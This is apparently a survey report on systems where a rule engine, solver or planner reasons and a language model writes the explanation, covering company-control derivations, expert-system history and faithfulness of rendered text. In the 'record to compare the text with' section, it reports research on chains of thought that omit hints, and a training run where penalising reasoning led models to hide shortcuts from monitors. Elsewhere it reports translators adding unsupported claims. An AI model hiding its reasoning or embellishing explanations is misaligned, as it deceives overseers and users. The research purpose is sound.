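# Language Models as Translators of Reasoning Done by Other Systems

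## Who reasons and who writes the explanation?

Some computer systems split the work of answering a question between two programs. The first, the reasoner, computes the answer by explicit steps. It can be a rule engine, a solver, a theorem prover, a planner or a program that queries a graph of linked records. The second is a language model, which puts the result and the reasons for it into ordinary sentences. *Please, Vadalog, tell me why* (Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates such a pair. A rule engine called Vadalog works out which companies control which others, and Llama 2, a language model from Meta, helps write up the reasons for an analyst. In this role the language model is a translator that contributes nothing to the answer, though its text may be all that the reader looks at.

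*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) divides the process between question and text into three stages: formalizing, deciding and narrating. Formalisation turns a question or document in ordinary language into facts, rules or formulas that a reasoner can work on. The reasoner then decides. Its bare answer (yes, no, "unsatisfiable") is the verdict, and the recorded steps from the given facts through the rules to that answer are the derivation. Rendering, which Huang and Deng call narrating, turns the verdict or the derivation into ordinary language.

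A language model can fill any of these places. A chatbot that answers a logic puzzle unaided fills all three, and a reader can't see where one ends and the next begins. In Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM, three research systems that Huang and Deng discuss, a model writes the formulas and a solver or theorem prover decides. The builders scored the final answers and assumed that any remaining errors came from formalisation. From here on, this report considers the case where a model renders and something else decides.

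Systems differ in who does the formalising. For company control, people wrote the rules in advance and a database supplies the facts. Llama 2 still does a small part of this work, because if an analyst types a question, the model has to identify the fact the analyst means. Ordinary code checks that the reasoner derived that fact before any explanation goes out. If the model picked the wrong fact but the reasoner had derived it, the check would not catch the mistake, and the analyst would get a good explanation of the wrong fact.

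### Company control, step by step

Financial authorities want to know who can make decisions in a company. A list of direct shareholders is not enough, because a parent company may hold its votes through subsidiaries. The ownership data form a knowledge graph, which here means a network whose nodes are companies and whose arrows carry the fraction of shares that one company owns in another. *The Vadalog System* (Bellomarini, Sallinger and Gottlob, 2018) points out that the term has no standard definition. For example, company A owns 0.56 of B, and B owns 0.62 of C, but A owns no shares in C directly. In the reasoner's notation, the two holdings are the facts `Owns(A, B, 0.56)` and `Owns(B, C, 0.62)`.

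A company controls another when it controls more than half of its shares, directly or through companies it controls. Baldazzi and colleagues write this as three rules, assuming one vote per share:

1. If x owns a fraction s of y, then x controls that fraction of y, via y itself.
   `Owns(x, y, s) → ControlledShares(x, y, y, s)`
2. If x controls z, and z owns a fraction s of y, then x controls that fraction of y via z.
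   `Control(x, z), Owns(z, y, s) → ControlledShares(x, z, y, s)`
3. If the fractions of y that x controls add up to more than 0.5, then x controls y.
   `ControlledShares(x, _, y, s), t = sum(s), t > 0.5 → Control(x, y)`

The reasoner applies the rules to the facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats until nothing new appears. Rule 2 needs a `Control` fact and rule 3 produces one, so the reasoner can derive control along a chain of any length. The derivation for A and C takes four steps.

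| Step | From | Rule | New fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Owns(A, B, 0.56)` | 1 | `ControlledShares(A, B, B, 0.56)` |
| 2 | step 1, and 0.56 > 0.5 | 3 | `Control(A, B)` |
| 3 | step 2 and `Owns(B, C, 0.62)` | 2 | `ControlledShares(A, B, C, 0.62)` |
| 4 | step 3, and 0.62 > 0.5 | 3 | `Control(A, C)` |

Vadalog stores this as a graph, with a node for every fact and an arrow from each fact to those that follow from it. The reasoner also derives that B controls C, by rules 1 and 3, but the derivation of `Control(A, C)` leaves that fact out because the conclusion does not depend on it.

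The summing in rule 3 is easy to overlook. Suppose A held 0.30 of a fourth company and B held 0.25 of it. Neither has a majority, but A controls 0.55 in all and therefore controls the company. Bellomarini and colleagues had earlier given a two-rule version of company control that, as printed, misses this case, because the first rule covers only direct majorities and the second adds up only the holdings of controlled companies. Adding that every company controls itself would fix this. A text could retell a derivation from either version perfectly and still mislead the reader if the rules differed from those in the law or those the analyst intended.

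Multiplying the stakes along the chain in the example gives 0.56 × 0.62, or about 0.35, which is A's indirect economic stake in C. Baldazzi and colleagues use a measure of this kind, integrated ownership, with a threshold of 20%, to decide whether two companies are too closely linked for one to guarantee the other's credit. The control rules don't multiply stakes, so an explanation that attributed A's control of C to a 35% stake would mix up two measures. This mistake is easy to make, and most readers probably wouldn't notice it.

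A rendering is sound if the derivation supports everything in it, complete if it includes everything the conclusion depends on, and faithful if it is both. "A controls C because A owns 62% of C" is unsound, since B owns those shares. "A controls C through B" is sound but incomplete, because it omits the shareholdings and the threshold. A reader could not tell from that sentence that the conclusion would no longer hold if A reduced its stake in B to exactly half by selling shares.

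### A record to compare the text with

Research on explaining neural networks uses "faithful" in a related sense. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility (how convincing people find an explanation) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer). An explanation can have one without the other. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful.

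They also describe systems in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations written by people, comments on another model's decision. The explanations from such systems are mainly plausible, with no guarantee that they are faithful to how the decision was made. This setup closely resembles a translator attached to a reasoner, but the translator can receive the derivation and retell it, whereas the generator has to come up with reasons for a decision whose steps nobody recorded. A translator that receives only the verdict has to do the same.

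A model that explains its own answer has no such record to work from. The explanation is usually a chain of thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes out before its final answer. People can read the working, but the computation behind each word happens in the network's internal numbers, and the working may not match it. For example, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that when the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path in the network approximates the sum and another determines its last digit. When researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is valid and gives the right sum, so a reader couldn't tell from the explanation alone that the model had used a different one.

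*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects many results of this type. In one set of experiments, researchers added an answer to the prompt as a hint and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, although the models often would have answered differently without it. In a trigonometry problem where the hint was 4, a model worked backwards and wrote an intermediate value that would give 4. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem.

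*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, reports that chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to get the task right, though models also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as finding that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others but still far from perfect.

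This seems unlikely to improve with time. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, according to Google's safety card, as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes, from two admittedly imperfect proxies, that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they grow more capable.

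Researchers cannot directly observe a model's decision process, so they use proxies to measure the faithfulness of its chain of thought. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions drawn from them can vary across tasks and models. Checking the company control explanation requires no proxy. A reader can compare the text with the four rows of the table, and can also lower A's holding in B to 0.49 and run the reasoner again. The conclusion then disappears, which shows that it depended on that fact.

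The translator is also a neural network, and how it chooses its words is as obscure as anything in the Claude example. This matters much less here because a checker only has to determine whether the words agree with the derivation, but someone still has to do that. Many solvers produce a certificate, such as a checkable proof, that lets a separate program confirm the verdict. However, as Huang and Deng stress, the certificate applies only to the answer to a formula, not to the sentence the user reads.

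### Explanation in expert systems

Programs could explain their derivations decades before language models existed. The best-known is MYCIN, a rule-based program from 1970s Stanford that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts how Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the Lisp code of the rule that had prompted the program's current question. The group realised that the same rule in English would be useful to a physician. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added a second one, HOW.

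*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a sample session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital and the physician types WHY. The program lists what it has already established, that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). It then prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty, that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. If the physician types WHY again, the program gives the higher-level goal, which is to identify the organism. The physician can type HOW to ask how the program knows something. For the conclusion that the organism is facultative, it cites rule 27. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician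 answered.

MYCIN produced these explanations from a stored record and a set of templates. The record, which the group called the history tree, held every goal the program had pursued, the rules it had tried for that goal, and the reason for each failure. MYCIN could therefore also explain why it had *not* reached some conclusion. A template is a fixed sentence with gaps that ordinary code fills from the derivation. MYCIN needed few templates because its builders wrote all the rules from a library of 60 basic functions, each with its own template.

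In a survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a clinical advice program. But William Clancey noticed a gap in MYCIN's explanations when he tried to teach medical students from its rules. One rule bars the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight. As Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the drug settles in developing bone and can permanently blacken the teeth. The rule doesn't include this reason, so MYCIN could cite the rule but couldn't justify it.

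William Swartout met the same difficulty in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares two ways of producing explanations. A programmer can write the sentences in advance and attach them to parts of the program, but someone may later change the code without updating them. Text generated from the code, or from a trace of its run, stays consistent with what the program does, but it also includes the program's internal bookkeeping. When the older digitalis program explained how it had dealt with a patient's thyroid condition, it reported that it had removed the condition from one internal list, added it to others and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, but it did not state plainly that it was about to cut the dose.

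Swartout's remedy was to have a second program write the adviser from a model of medical causes and a set of treatment principles, and to keep a record of how it did so. A physician who asked why the new version needed the patient's potassium level got a medical reason. Low potassium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm, so the program lowers the dose if potassium is low. Somebody first had to write the causes and principles in a formal language.

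The company-control derivation has the gap that Clancey found. It records that 0.62 is more than 0.5 but not why the threshold is one half, so templates filled from it cannot supply the reason. Text from a long derivation also becomes hard to follow, so Baldazzi and colleagues fill the templates first and then pass the result to Llama 2. A language model can make such text easier to read, but it can also add, from its training data, that a majority of shares normally decides a vote. This addition is true and helpful, but it is unsound by the definition above because the derivation does not contain it, and nothing in the finished paragraph would distinguish it from what the reasoner had worked out.

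## Which systems are built this way?

Developers have attached language models to most kinds of reasoner, from rule engines to the solvers that plan supply chains. Few use the model only to put the reasoner's results into words. The same model usually interprets the user's question too, and often chooses the query or selects which results to report. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, reviews systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. It compares them on the same questions rather than sorting them into fixed classes. These questions include which way information passes between the network and the symbols, and what the design guarantees, if anything. The useful questions about a translator are narrower: what it receives from the reasoner, what it returns, and what it is free to choose.

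### Rule engines and answer set programming

AutoConcierge, a restaurant adviser from the University of Texas at Dallas, is a clear early example of a system whose language model is meant only to translate. *Automated Interactive Domain-Specific Conversational Agents that Understand Human Dialogs* (Zeng, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2023) describes how GPT-3 turns each message into predicates, which are short formal statements such as `family-friendly(no)`. A reasoner called s(CASP) then uses an answer set program to determine which preference to ask about next and which restaurant fits. Such a program is a set of rules that can include defaults with exceptions (birds fly, unless they are penguins). The knowledge base holds nine properties for each restaurant, including its cuisine, price range, customer rating and address. GPT-3 turns the predicates for the chosen restaurant back into a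 sentence.

*Reliable Conversational Agents under ASP Control that Understand Natural Language* (Zeng, 2025) includes a conversation with the predicates shown after each turn. The user will eat anything except curry, and the system records that the cuisine must not be Indian or Thai, because its rules link curry to both. "Less than fifteen dollars" becomes the price range "cheap". The system recommends Southern Recipes Grill, which has budget-friendly American food and an average customer rating. It doesn't mention that it ruled out every Thai restaurant, including any with plenty of dishes that aren't curry. When the user asks for the address, the reply adds that the food is "delicious", though none of the nine properties concerns taste and customers rated the place only average.

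The prompt may encourage this. GPT-3 learns to write replies from a few examples, one of which pairs a restaurant's name, cuisine and phone number with a text that suggests calling to make a reservation. The predicates don't include whether the restaurant takes reservations. The example also contains no reasons for choosing the restaurant. s(CASP) can produce a proof tree showing the full derivation, but a model that receives only a restaurant's properties can't explain why the rules picked it. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-3 got 89.33% of predicates right on 500 restaurant descriptions, but this doesn't measure how well it writes replies.

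Zeng's second chatbot, AutoCompanion, uses the same architecture to talk about films and books, but almost everything it tells the user comes from GPT-4. The rules choose only a topic and an attitude. For example, they might choose a plot episode in *Inception* and a positive view of it, and GPT-4 then comes up with the zero-gravity hotel scene. Zeng left the content to GPT-4 because collecting the plots of thousands of films and books would be too hard, and describes that content as usually reliable.

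### Prolog and Vadalog

Prolog is a logic programming language that answers a query by working backwards through rules to known facts. *A Prolog Synergized Language Model* (Vakharia, Kufeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses it to answer questions about the campus of the University of California, Santa Cruz. GPT-3.5 translates the question into a Prolog query and translates Prolog's result back into English. Another call to GPT-3.5 writes the answer from the original question and the translated result.

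The model has a lot of freedom in that last call. When a user asked where to eat, Prolog established that he prefers Thai food and that Stevenson College serves a Thai lunch on Mondays, and it returned `stevenson`. The written answer correctly recommended Stevenson, but because it "offers a variety of dining options", not because of the Thai lunch. When the user asked where to study, Prolog returned only "quiet" and "wifi", and the model named the McHenry Library. When the user asked whether the pool was busy, Prolog checked that the pool was open and outdoors and returned the weather, which was sunny. The model then reasoned that students might want to cool off. In the last two cases the model supplied the answer as well as the wording, even though the system has a symbolic reasoner and prints its steps.

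The Vadalog reasoner, which the Bank of Italy developed with the University of Oxford and TU Wien, gives its translator more information. *Reasoning in the Financial Space with the Vadalog System*, by Baldazzi, Bellomarini and Sallinger, describes a platform called KG-Roar, in which an analyst starts a reasoning task and then asks questions about the resulting graph in ordinary language. A retrieval step finds the relevant derived facts and passes them to the model with their derivation paths, which show why each fact holds. The model still has to connect the question with the right facts and decide how much of the path to report, although templates supply most of the wording in the company-control example.

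Some of Vadalog's conclusions are harder to put into words than those about company control. Its rules about loan collateral can have weights such as 0.9, and the reasoner then estimates a probability for each conclusion. In another program, a bank's default leads to an investigation that has no name yet, so Vadalog creates a placeholder for it. A text would be unsound if it presented a probabilistic conclusion as certain or made up a name for the investigation.

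### Logic solvers and theorem provers

In Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM, the language model writes the formulas and the solver's verdict is nearly the whole output, so there is little to put into words. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Answer Set Programs* (2023) uses the same approach for logic puzzles, but has GPT-3 paraphrase the clues first. According to one clue, one of Sue Simpson and the bioengineering prize winner won in 1976 and the other in 1968. GPT-3 adds that they are different people. The clue implies this and the solver needs it, but paraphrasing also lets the model add assumptions to the problem before any reasoning takes place.

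A more recent system of this type scored worse than a language model alone. In *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, Chen (2025) had Llama 2 write premises from its own knowledge and a second model turn them into code for Clingo, an answer set solver. The system answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock. It got 54.5% right, compared with 60.6% for Llama 2 with an ordinary chain of thought. Chen attributes the loss to the translation into code. For example, if one premise contains "1519" and another "16th century", Clingo can't compare the two. The loss may also arise because a model working alone can reach the right answer even when its stated premises don't support it, while Clingo can't. Both models were small and are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

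The division of labour has clearer benefits when ordinary code does the formalising. Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, built a router for a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer that can only run small language models. The router is a simple state machine, learned from examples, that sorts questions by their pattern (such as a command, then a number, then an operator). It sends arithmetic, algebra and formal logic to exact solvers, and only word problems to the language model, Phi-4-mini. On 75 test questions in arithmetic, algebra and formal logic, the system made no errors and took 1 to 11 milliseconds on each.

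Sadhu and colleagues compared this with an agent that had the same model and solvers, but whose model had to call the solvers itself. The agent got 95% of the arithmetic right, 76% of the algebra and 59% of the logic. It often failed to call the logic engine, and many of its algebra calls were malformed. Over all four kinds of question, the router scored 98.3% and the agent 58.7%. This gap overstates the benefit of routing, because the router's score also depends on letting the model write up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) on each word problem. With a limit of 30 tokens, the router scored 78.0%. The test questions were also easy to tell apart. Hand-written rules sorted them perfectly too, and questions from real users would be messier.

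For three quarters of the test questions, then, it was best not to use the language model. This works when a verdict alone is enough, but even a "no" can need explaining, because the router's logic engine returns "no" whenever it can't derive a statement from the facts. The statement may be false, or the facts may leave it open.

### Planners and schedulers

*TRACE-CS* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025), presented at the AAAI conference, describes an assistant that answers questions about a computer science student's eight-semester course schedule, such as why it contains one course rather than another. An encoder writes every requirement, such as a prerequisite or a credit limit, as a logical formula with an English label. GPT-4 turns the student's question into a formula, and the student confirms that it has interpreted the question correctly before the assistant continues. An explainer then uses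 a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, to find the requirements that account for the choice. GPT-4 turns the formulas for those requirements, along with their labels, into sentences.

In this design, the model chooses little beyond wording and order in the last step. Vasileiou and Yeoh checked the system's explanations for 100 questions by hand and found all of them correct, though with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be around 3%. GPT-4 on its own was correct for 44%, or 49% when the prompt included examples. Current models would probably do much better unaided, so the gap in accuracy has presumably shrunk, but there would still be no derivation to check their explanations against.

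A robot's plan and logs contain more than a user would want to read. In *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (2026), a planner works out what the robot should do, and the software attaches logs, such as visual heatmaps and navigation feedback, to individual steps of the plan. When a user asks about the robot's past behaviour, a language model selects the relevant steps and merges their logs into one explanation.

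The test used 180 questions about six plans. The model's selections reached an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 means that it picked every relevant step and no others. A method that takes less computation and compares texts by numerical similarity reached 0.62, and one that matches keywords and syntax reached 0.02, probably because people don't phrase their questions in the planner's terms. These results are a good reason to let a model select the steps. But if the model overlooks a step, the explanation will leave it out, even if the rest is sound. In a preliminary study, 30 participants tended to prefer the merged explanations to the raw logs.

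### Optimisation solvers

An optimisation solver looks for the best solution that meets a list of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery plan. Its search can run through a huge number of partial solutions, and retelling it would explain nothing to a planner. Builders have therefore had the translator report other things, such as how the result changes when the problem is altered and solved again, or which constraints rule out what the user had in mind.

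OptiGuide, a Microsoft system that answers questions about the supply of servers to the company's data centres, takes the first approach. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) explains it using the example of a coffee company with three suppliers and two roasteries. A user asks what would happen if supplier 1 could not ship to roastery 2. GPT-4 writes a line of code that sets those shipments to zero, a safeguard checks the code, and the solver, Gurobi, computes a new plan. GPT-4 then uses the solver's output to compare the new plan with the old one in writing. Before OptiGuide, answering one such question at Microsoft took more than three operators and an engineer.

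GPT-4 is therefore used at both the start and the end of the process, and a mistake in the code it writes at the start can make the answer wrong. With ten similar examples in the prompt, OptiGuide reached 93% accuracy, compared with at most 84% when the examples came from other types of question and 59% with no examples. The scoring was strict, since one wrong answer failed a whole group of related questions. Some of the wrong code ran without an error message, and when that happens the final text can accurately describe the answer to a different question from the one the user asked.

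Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models*, let the model add and delete constraints more freely and ask it for fuller explanations. With GPT-4 Turbo and one example in the prompt, their system correctly solved 95.33% of 300 questions, compared with 69.33% for OptiGuide. In their sample case, an airline limits itself to 15 aircraft of one type and 30 of another. The explanation gives the new limits as the reason the minimum cost rises from $200,000 to $215,000, which is right, since nothing else changed, but it doesn't identify which limit raised the cost.

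The text also suggests that the airline might have maintenance problems and rates the impact of the change at about 8 out of 10. The solver produced neither. The only other number behind the text is 100, the number of entries that differ between the old and new versions of the problem. The text cites this count as evidence of a substantial impact, but it measures how much the formulation changed. Adding a limit too high for the airline to ever reach would also raise the count without changing the cost. Experts nevertheless gave the system's explanations an average of about 9.4 out of 10, which suggests that readers don't much mind such additions, or even like them.

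Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, take the second approach, and the result is much closer to a derivation. Their system, LLMxMIP, explains study plans for a six-semester degree that starts in autumn. Suppose a student asks why Programming Fundamentals is not in semester 4. The system adds two constraints to the original problem:

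- `x(PF, 4) = 1`: the course takes place in semester 4.
- `f(x) ≤ f*`: the new plan is at least as good as the best plan, where `f` measures the distance between the skills the plan provides and those the student's desired job requires, and `f*` is its lowest possible value.

If no plan satisfies all the constraints, the solver CPLEX looks for a minimal conflict, which is a set of constraints that can't all hold but could if any one were removed. In the example, it consists of the student's request and eight rules of the degree. Two courses build on Programming Fundamentals, and both run only in spring, so the student could take them in semester 6 at the earliest. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory and requires one of those two courses first, but it runs only in autumn, and there is no autumn semester left after semester 6.

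This conflict doesn't include the constraint on quality, so the student's plan breaks the rules of the degree. If the conflict did include it, the plan would be possible but worse than the recommended one. If there were no conflict, the two plans would be equally good.

LLMxMIP then links every two constraints that share a variable and uses a template to put each constraint into words. Lera-Leri and colleagues prove that the resulting graph is always connected. If it had two separate parts, one of them would be contradictory on its own, and the conflict would not be minimal. The language model receives this graph and writes the explanation. Experts define the possible questions and the wording of the constraints beforehand, so this system comes closest to confining the model to rendering. The model's explanations contained more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors with the graph than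 without it. Even a faithful explanation can be incomplete, because a problem can have several minimal conflicts and CPLEX returns only one. A student who resolves that conflict may run into another that the explanation didn't cover.

This approach is still unusual. *ORPilot* (May 2026) noted that commercial solvers already report conflicting constraints but that no optimisation tool with a language model used those reports. When ORPilot's solver finds that a problem has no solution, the tool sends the problem back to the model for revision. That helps if the model made a mistake in the formulation. But if the user's requirements contradict each other, the user needs to know, and repeated revision may instead produce a good plan for a different problem. The agents in *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) have even more freedom, since they can rewrite constraints and objectives, call the solver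 and summarise the results during a chat.

The table lists the main systems roughly in order of how much they leave to the language model, starting with the least.

| System | Reasoner | What the model receives for writing | What it returns | What is left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge router, Sadhu and colleagues | Arithmetic, algebra and logic engines | Nothing, except for word problems | Nothing, except for word problems | Word problems only |
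| LLMxMIP, Lera-Leri and colleagues | CPLEX | Conflicting constraints in template sentences, with their links | An explanation | Wording, order, omissions |
| TRACE-CS, Vasileiou and Yeoh | SAT-based explainer | Formulas with English labels | An explanation | The same, plus reading the question, which the user confirms |
| KG-Roar, Baldazzi and colleagues | Vadalog | Derived facts and derivation paths | Answers with reasons | Reading the question, choosing among the retrieved facts |
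| AutoConcierge, Zeng and colleagues | s(CASP) | Properties of one restaurant | A recommendation | Reading every message, wording |
| Robot pipeline, *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* | Task planner | Plan steps and their logs | A merged explanation | Which steps to report |
| OptiGuide, Li and colleagues | Gurobi | Solver output | A comparison of plans | Writing the change to the problem, choosing what to report |
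| Explainable operations research, Zhang and colleagues | Gurobi | Old and new results, a count of changes | An explanation of the change and its effects | The same, plus motives and an impact rating |
| Campus assistant, Vakharia and colleagues | Prolog | The question and a translated result | An answer | Writing the query, the reasons, sometimes the answer itself |
| AutoCompanion, Zeng | Answer set program | A topic and an attitude | A conversational reply | Nearly all of the content |

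## How is a derivation turned into text?

Programmers generated text from data long before language models existed, usually in several steps. *Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2026) lists the classical ones: decide what to say, put it in order, merge small facts into longer sentences, choose the words, decide how to refer to things (by name or with a pronoun, for instance) and get the grammar right. Turning a derivation into text takes much the same steps. The system has to extract the part that supports the conclusion, order it, word each step, join and shorten the sentences, and adapt the result to the reader. Ordinary code can do all of this. Developers who add a language model tend to use it to join, shorten and adapt the text, and some use it for more of the steps.

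### Extracting the reasons

For company control, code extracts the derivation. *Explaining Enterprise Knowledge Graphs with Large Language Models and Ontological Reasoning* (Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues, 2024) gives the algorithm behind KG-Roar's explanations. It starts from the fact to be explained and collects the facts behind it, step by step, back to the shareholdings in the database. Because the control rules add up shares, the code also collects every holding that contributed to a sum. Otherwise, a company that gained control through two minority stakes might appear to have gained it through one. For `Control(A, C)`, the code collects two shareholdings and the four facts that the reasoner derived from them.

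Many conclusions have more than one derivation, so extraction can also involve choosing among them. In *HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a program listed every derivation that had no superfluous steps for each of 1,379 questions about legal and financial rules, and found an average of 192 per question. A text based on only one of these derivations can be sound and still mislead the reader about what would change the answer, as with the conflicts in the degree planner.

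Code can lose a premise at this step too. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026), a survey of explanation tools for answer set programming, uses an example program about donkeys. The manager sells an old donkey unless it is a musician, and a donkey is a musician unless the manager sells it. For a donkey aged 25, the program has two solutions, one in which the manager sells it and one in which it is a musician. When a user asks why the manager sold the donkey, the tool xASP2 displays three reasons: it is a donkey, it is old, and it is assumed not to be a musician. Another tool, xclingo, displays only the first two, because its graphs link facts that are true in the solution and leave out conditions that something is not the case. Both of those facts also hold in the solution where the donkey is a musician, so they can't by themselves explain the sale. A translator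 that receives the shorter graph could only guess the missing condition.

Leaving the extraction to a language model can cause a different error, in which the model gives a reason where none exists. In the study-plan example, the student could take Programming Fundamentals in semester 3 without making the plan any worse, so the solver finds no conflict. Lera-Leri and colleagues also asked a language model directly why the course was not in semester 3, giving it only the plan and the degree data. The question presupposed a reason, and the model answered, falsely, that taking the course then would break the prerequisites of subjects that come earlier in the plan.

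### Putting them in order

KG-Roar orders the steps of a derivation with a breadth-first search, which visits all the facts one step away from its starting point before those two steps away. In the company-control example, the text runs from the shareholdings to the conclusion, so each sentence relies only on earlier ones. Baldazzi and colleagues say this order respects logical dependency, but a plain breadth-first search doesn't guarantee that.

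Suppose B owned 0.30 of C and 0.60 of D, and D owned another 0.30 of C. A would then control 0.60 of C, half through B and half through D. Working back from that conclusion, the search reaches "A controls B" after two steps, because counting B's own stake in C toward A's total depends on it, and "A controls 0.60 of D via B" after three. If the text reversed this order, it would rely on A's control of B before establishing it. Code can easily prevent this by placing every fact after all the facts it depends on. A model that receives the sentences in the wrong order might correct the order, but it might also invent a connection to make them fit.

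### Wording each step

To word the steps, KG-Roar uses a glossary with one entry for each predicate. `Owns(x, y, s)` becomes "x owns s shares of y", `ControlledShares(x, z, y, s)` becomes "x controls s of y via z", and `Control(x, y)` becomes "x controls y". Code puts whatever a rule needed after the word "Since" and whatever the rule produced after "then". It joins conditions with "and" and writes the sign `>` as "is higher than". Baldazzi and colleagues print the result for A and C:

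| Step | Since … | and … | then … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A owns 0.56 shares of B | | A controls 0.56 of B via B |
| 2 | A controls 0.56 of B via B | 0.56 is higher than 0.5 | A controls B |
| 3 | A controls B | B owns 0.62 shares of C | A controls 0.62 of C via B |
| 4 | A controls 0.62 of C via B | 0.62 is higher than 0.5 | A controls C |

These sentences contain everything the conclusion depends on, but "0.56 shares" is wrong if read literally, since A owns 56% of the shares, not about half of one share. The mistake is in the glossary, so every explanation repeats it, and one correction there would fix them all.

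A model can do part of this step. *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (Hattori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara, 2025) translates proofs from Lean, a system for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each command in a proof has one or more templates, such as "By using …, … becomes …", with gaps for the theorems, the old goal and the new goal. GPT-4.1-mini is given plain-language descriptions of the theorems and fills the gaps, because formulas and theorem names often need rephrasing.

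The first author rated 1,242 steps from 38 proofs. With templates, 89% were correct, compared with 54% when the model chose its own wording. Most of the difference came from omissions and padding. Without templates, 19% of the sentences left out something necessary and 24% included something unnecessary; with templates, these figures fell to 1.5% and 4%. False statements were more common with templates, at 5.2% against 2.5%. Hattrori and colleagues attribute this to the greater detail of the sentences, which gave the model more to get wrong.

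### Joining and shortening

The four template sentences for A and C already come to 70 words, and longer derivations quickly become unreadable. In HOLogicBench, questions average 309 tokens, while the reasoning traces that Wu and colleagues produced from the derivations average about 6,800 tokens per question.

KG-Roar sends its template text to Llama 2 with the request "Please produce a more readable version of the explanation". The model's 37-word version begins, "A's direct ownership of 0.56 of B translates to its control over B." This merges steps 1 and 2 but drops the comparison of 0.56 with one half, so it doesn't explain why that stake is enough. The second sentence retells step 3 correctly: B owns 0.62 of C, so A controls that stake through B. The third sentence is "As the percentage exceeds 0.5, A effectively controls C." The text hasn't mentioned a percentage, so the phrase could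 refer to 0.56 or 0.62. Most readers will probably settle on 0.62, and some will guess that the same threshold applied to B. The model also added "effectively", which could suggest that A controls C in practice but not formally, a distinction that isn't in the rules.

Baldazzi and colleagues describe the refined text as highly accurate but don't measure its accuracy. The text is incomplete by this report's definition, and the omission wasn't needed to keep it short. This version keeps both comparisons in 29 words: "A owns 56% of B, which is more than half, so A controls B. B owns 62% of C, also more than half, so A controls C through B."

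Code can make many such mergers. Ranta's system, Informath, translates formal mathematics into English, French, German and Swedish. For example, it can turn "x is even or x is odd" into "x is even or odd". But joining sentences can create ambiguity even without a model. "It is not the case that n is odd and n is prime" could mean that n is not both, or that n is prime but not odd. When Ranta asked people about "every number is not even", some took it to mean that not all numbers are even and others that none are. Informath avoids producing sentences like that one, and it ranks the remaining versions, often thousands of them, with penalties for length, complexity and alternative readings. Ranta suggests that a language model could do the ranking. Every candidate would already have the right meaning, so at worst the model would pick one that is awkward or ambiguous.

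A model that writes the joined text itself has more freedom, and it does better with help from the derivation's structure. Hattrori and colleagues tried two ways of turning the worded steps of 17 proofs into continuous text. In one, GPT-4.1-mini summarized each sub-proof separately and then used these summaries in the larger proof. In the other, it received all the steps at once. Four of the 17 texts produced all at once contained reasoning that was not in the original proof, serious logical inconsistencies, or both. The texts built up from sub-proofs had no such problems. Yet the two sets scored nearly the same on coverage of expected key points, at 0.86 and 0.83, so coverage is evidently a poor test of whether the argument connecting those points is valid.

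Lera-Leri and colleagues found a similar benefit in a different setting. They gave GPT-4o the reasons for a plan as template sentences, either in a plain list or with the links between them. Its explanations of study plans mentioned 64% of the reasons when it was given the list and 84% when it was also given the links. For project schedules, the link information raised the share from 69% to 85%. The list was enough when there were fewer than five reasons.

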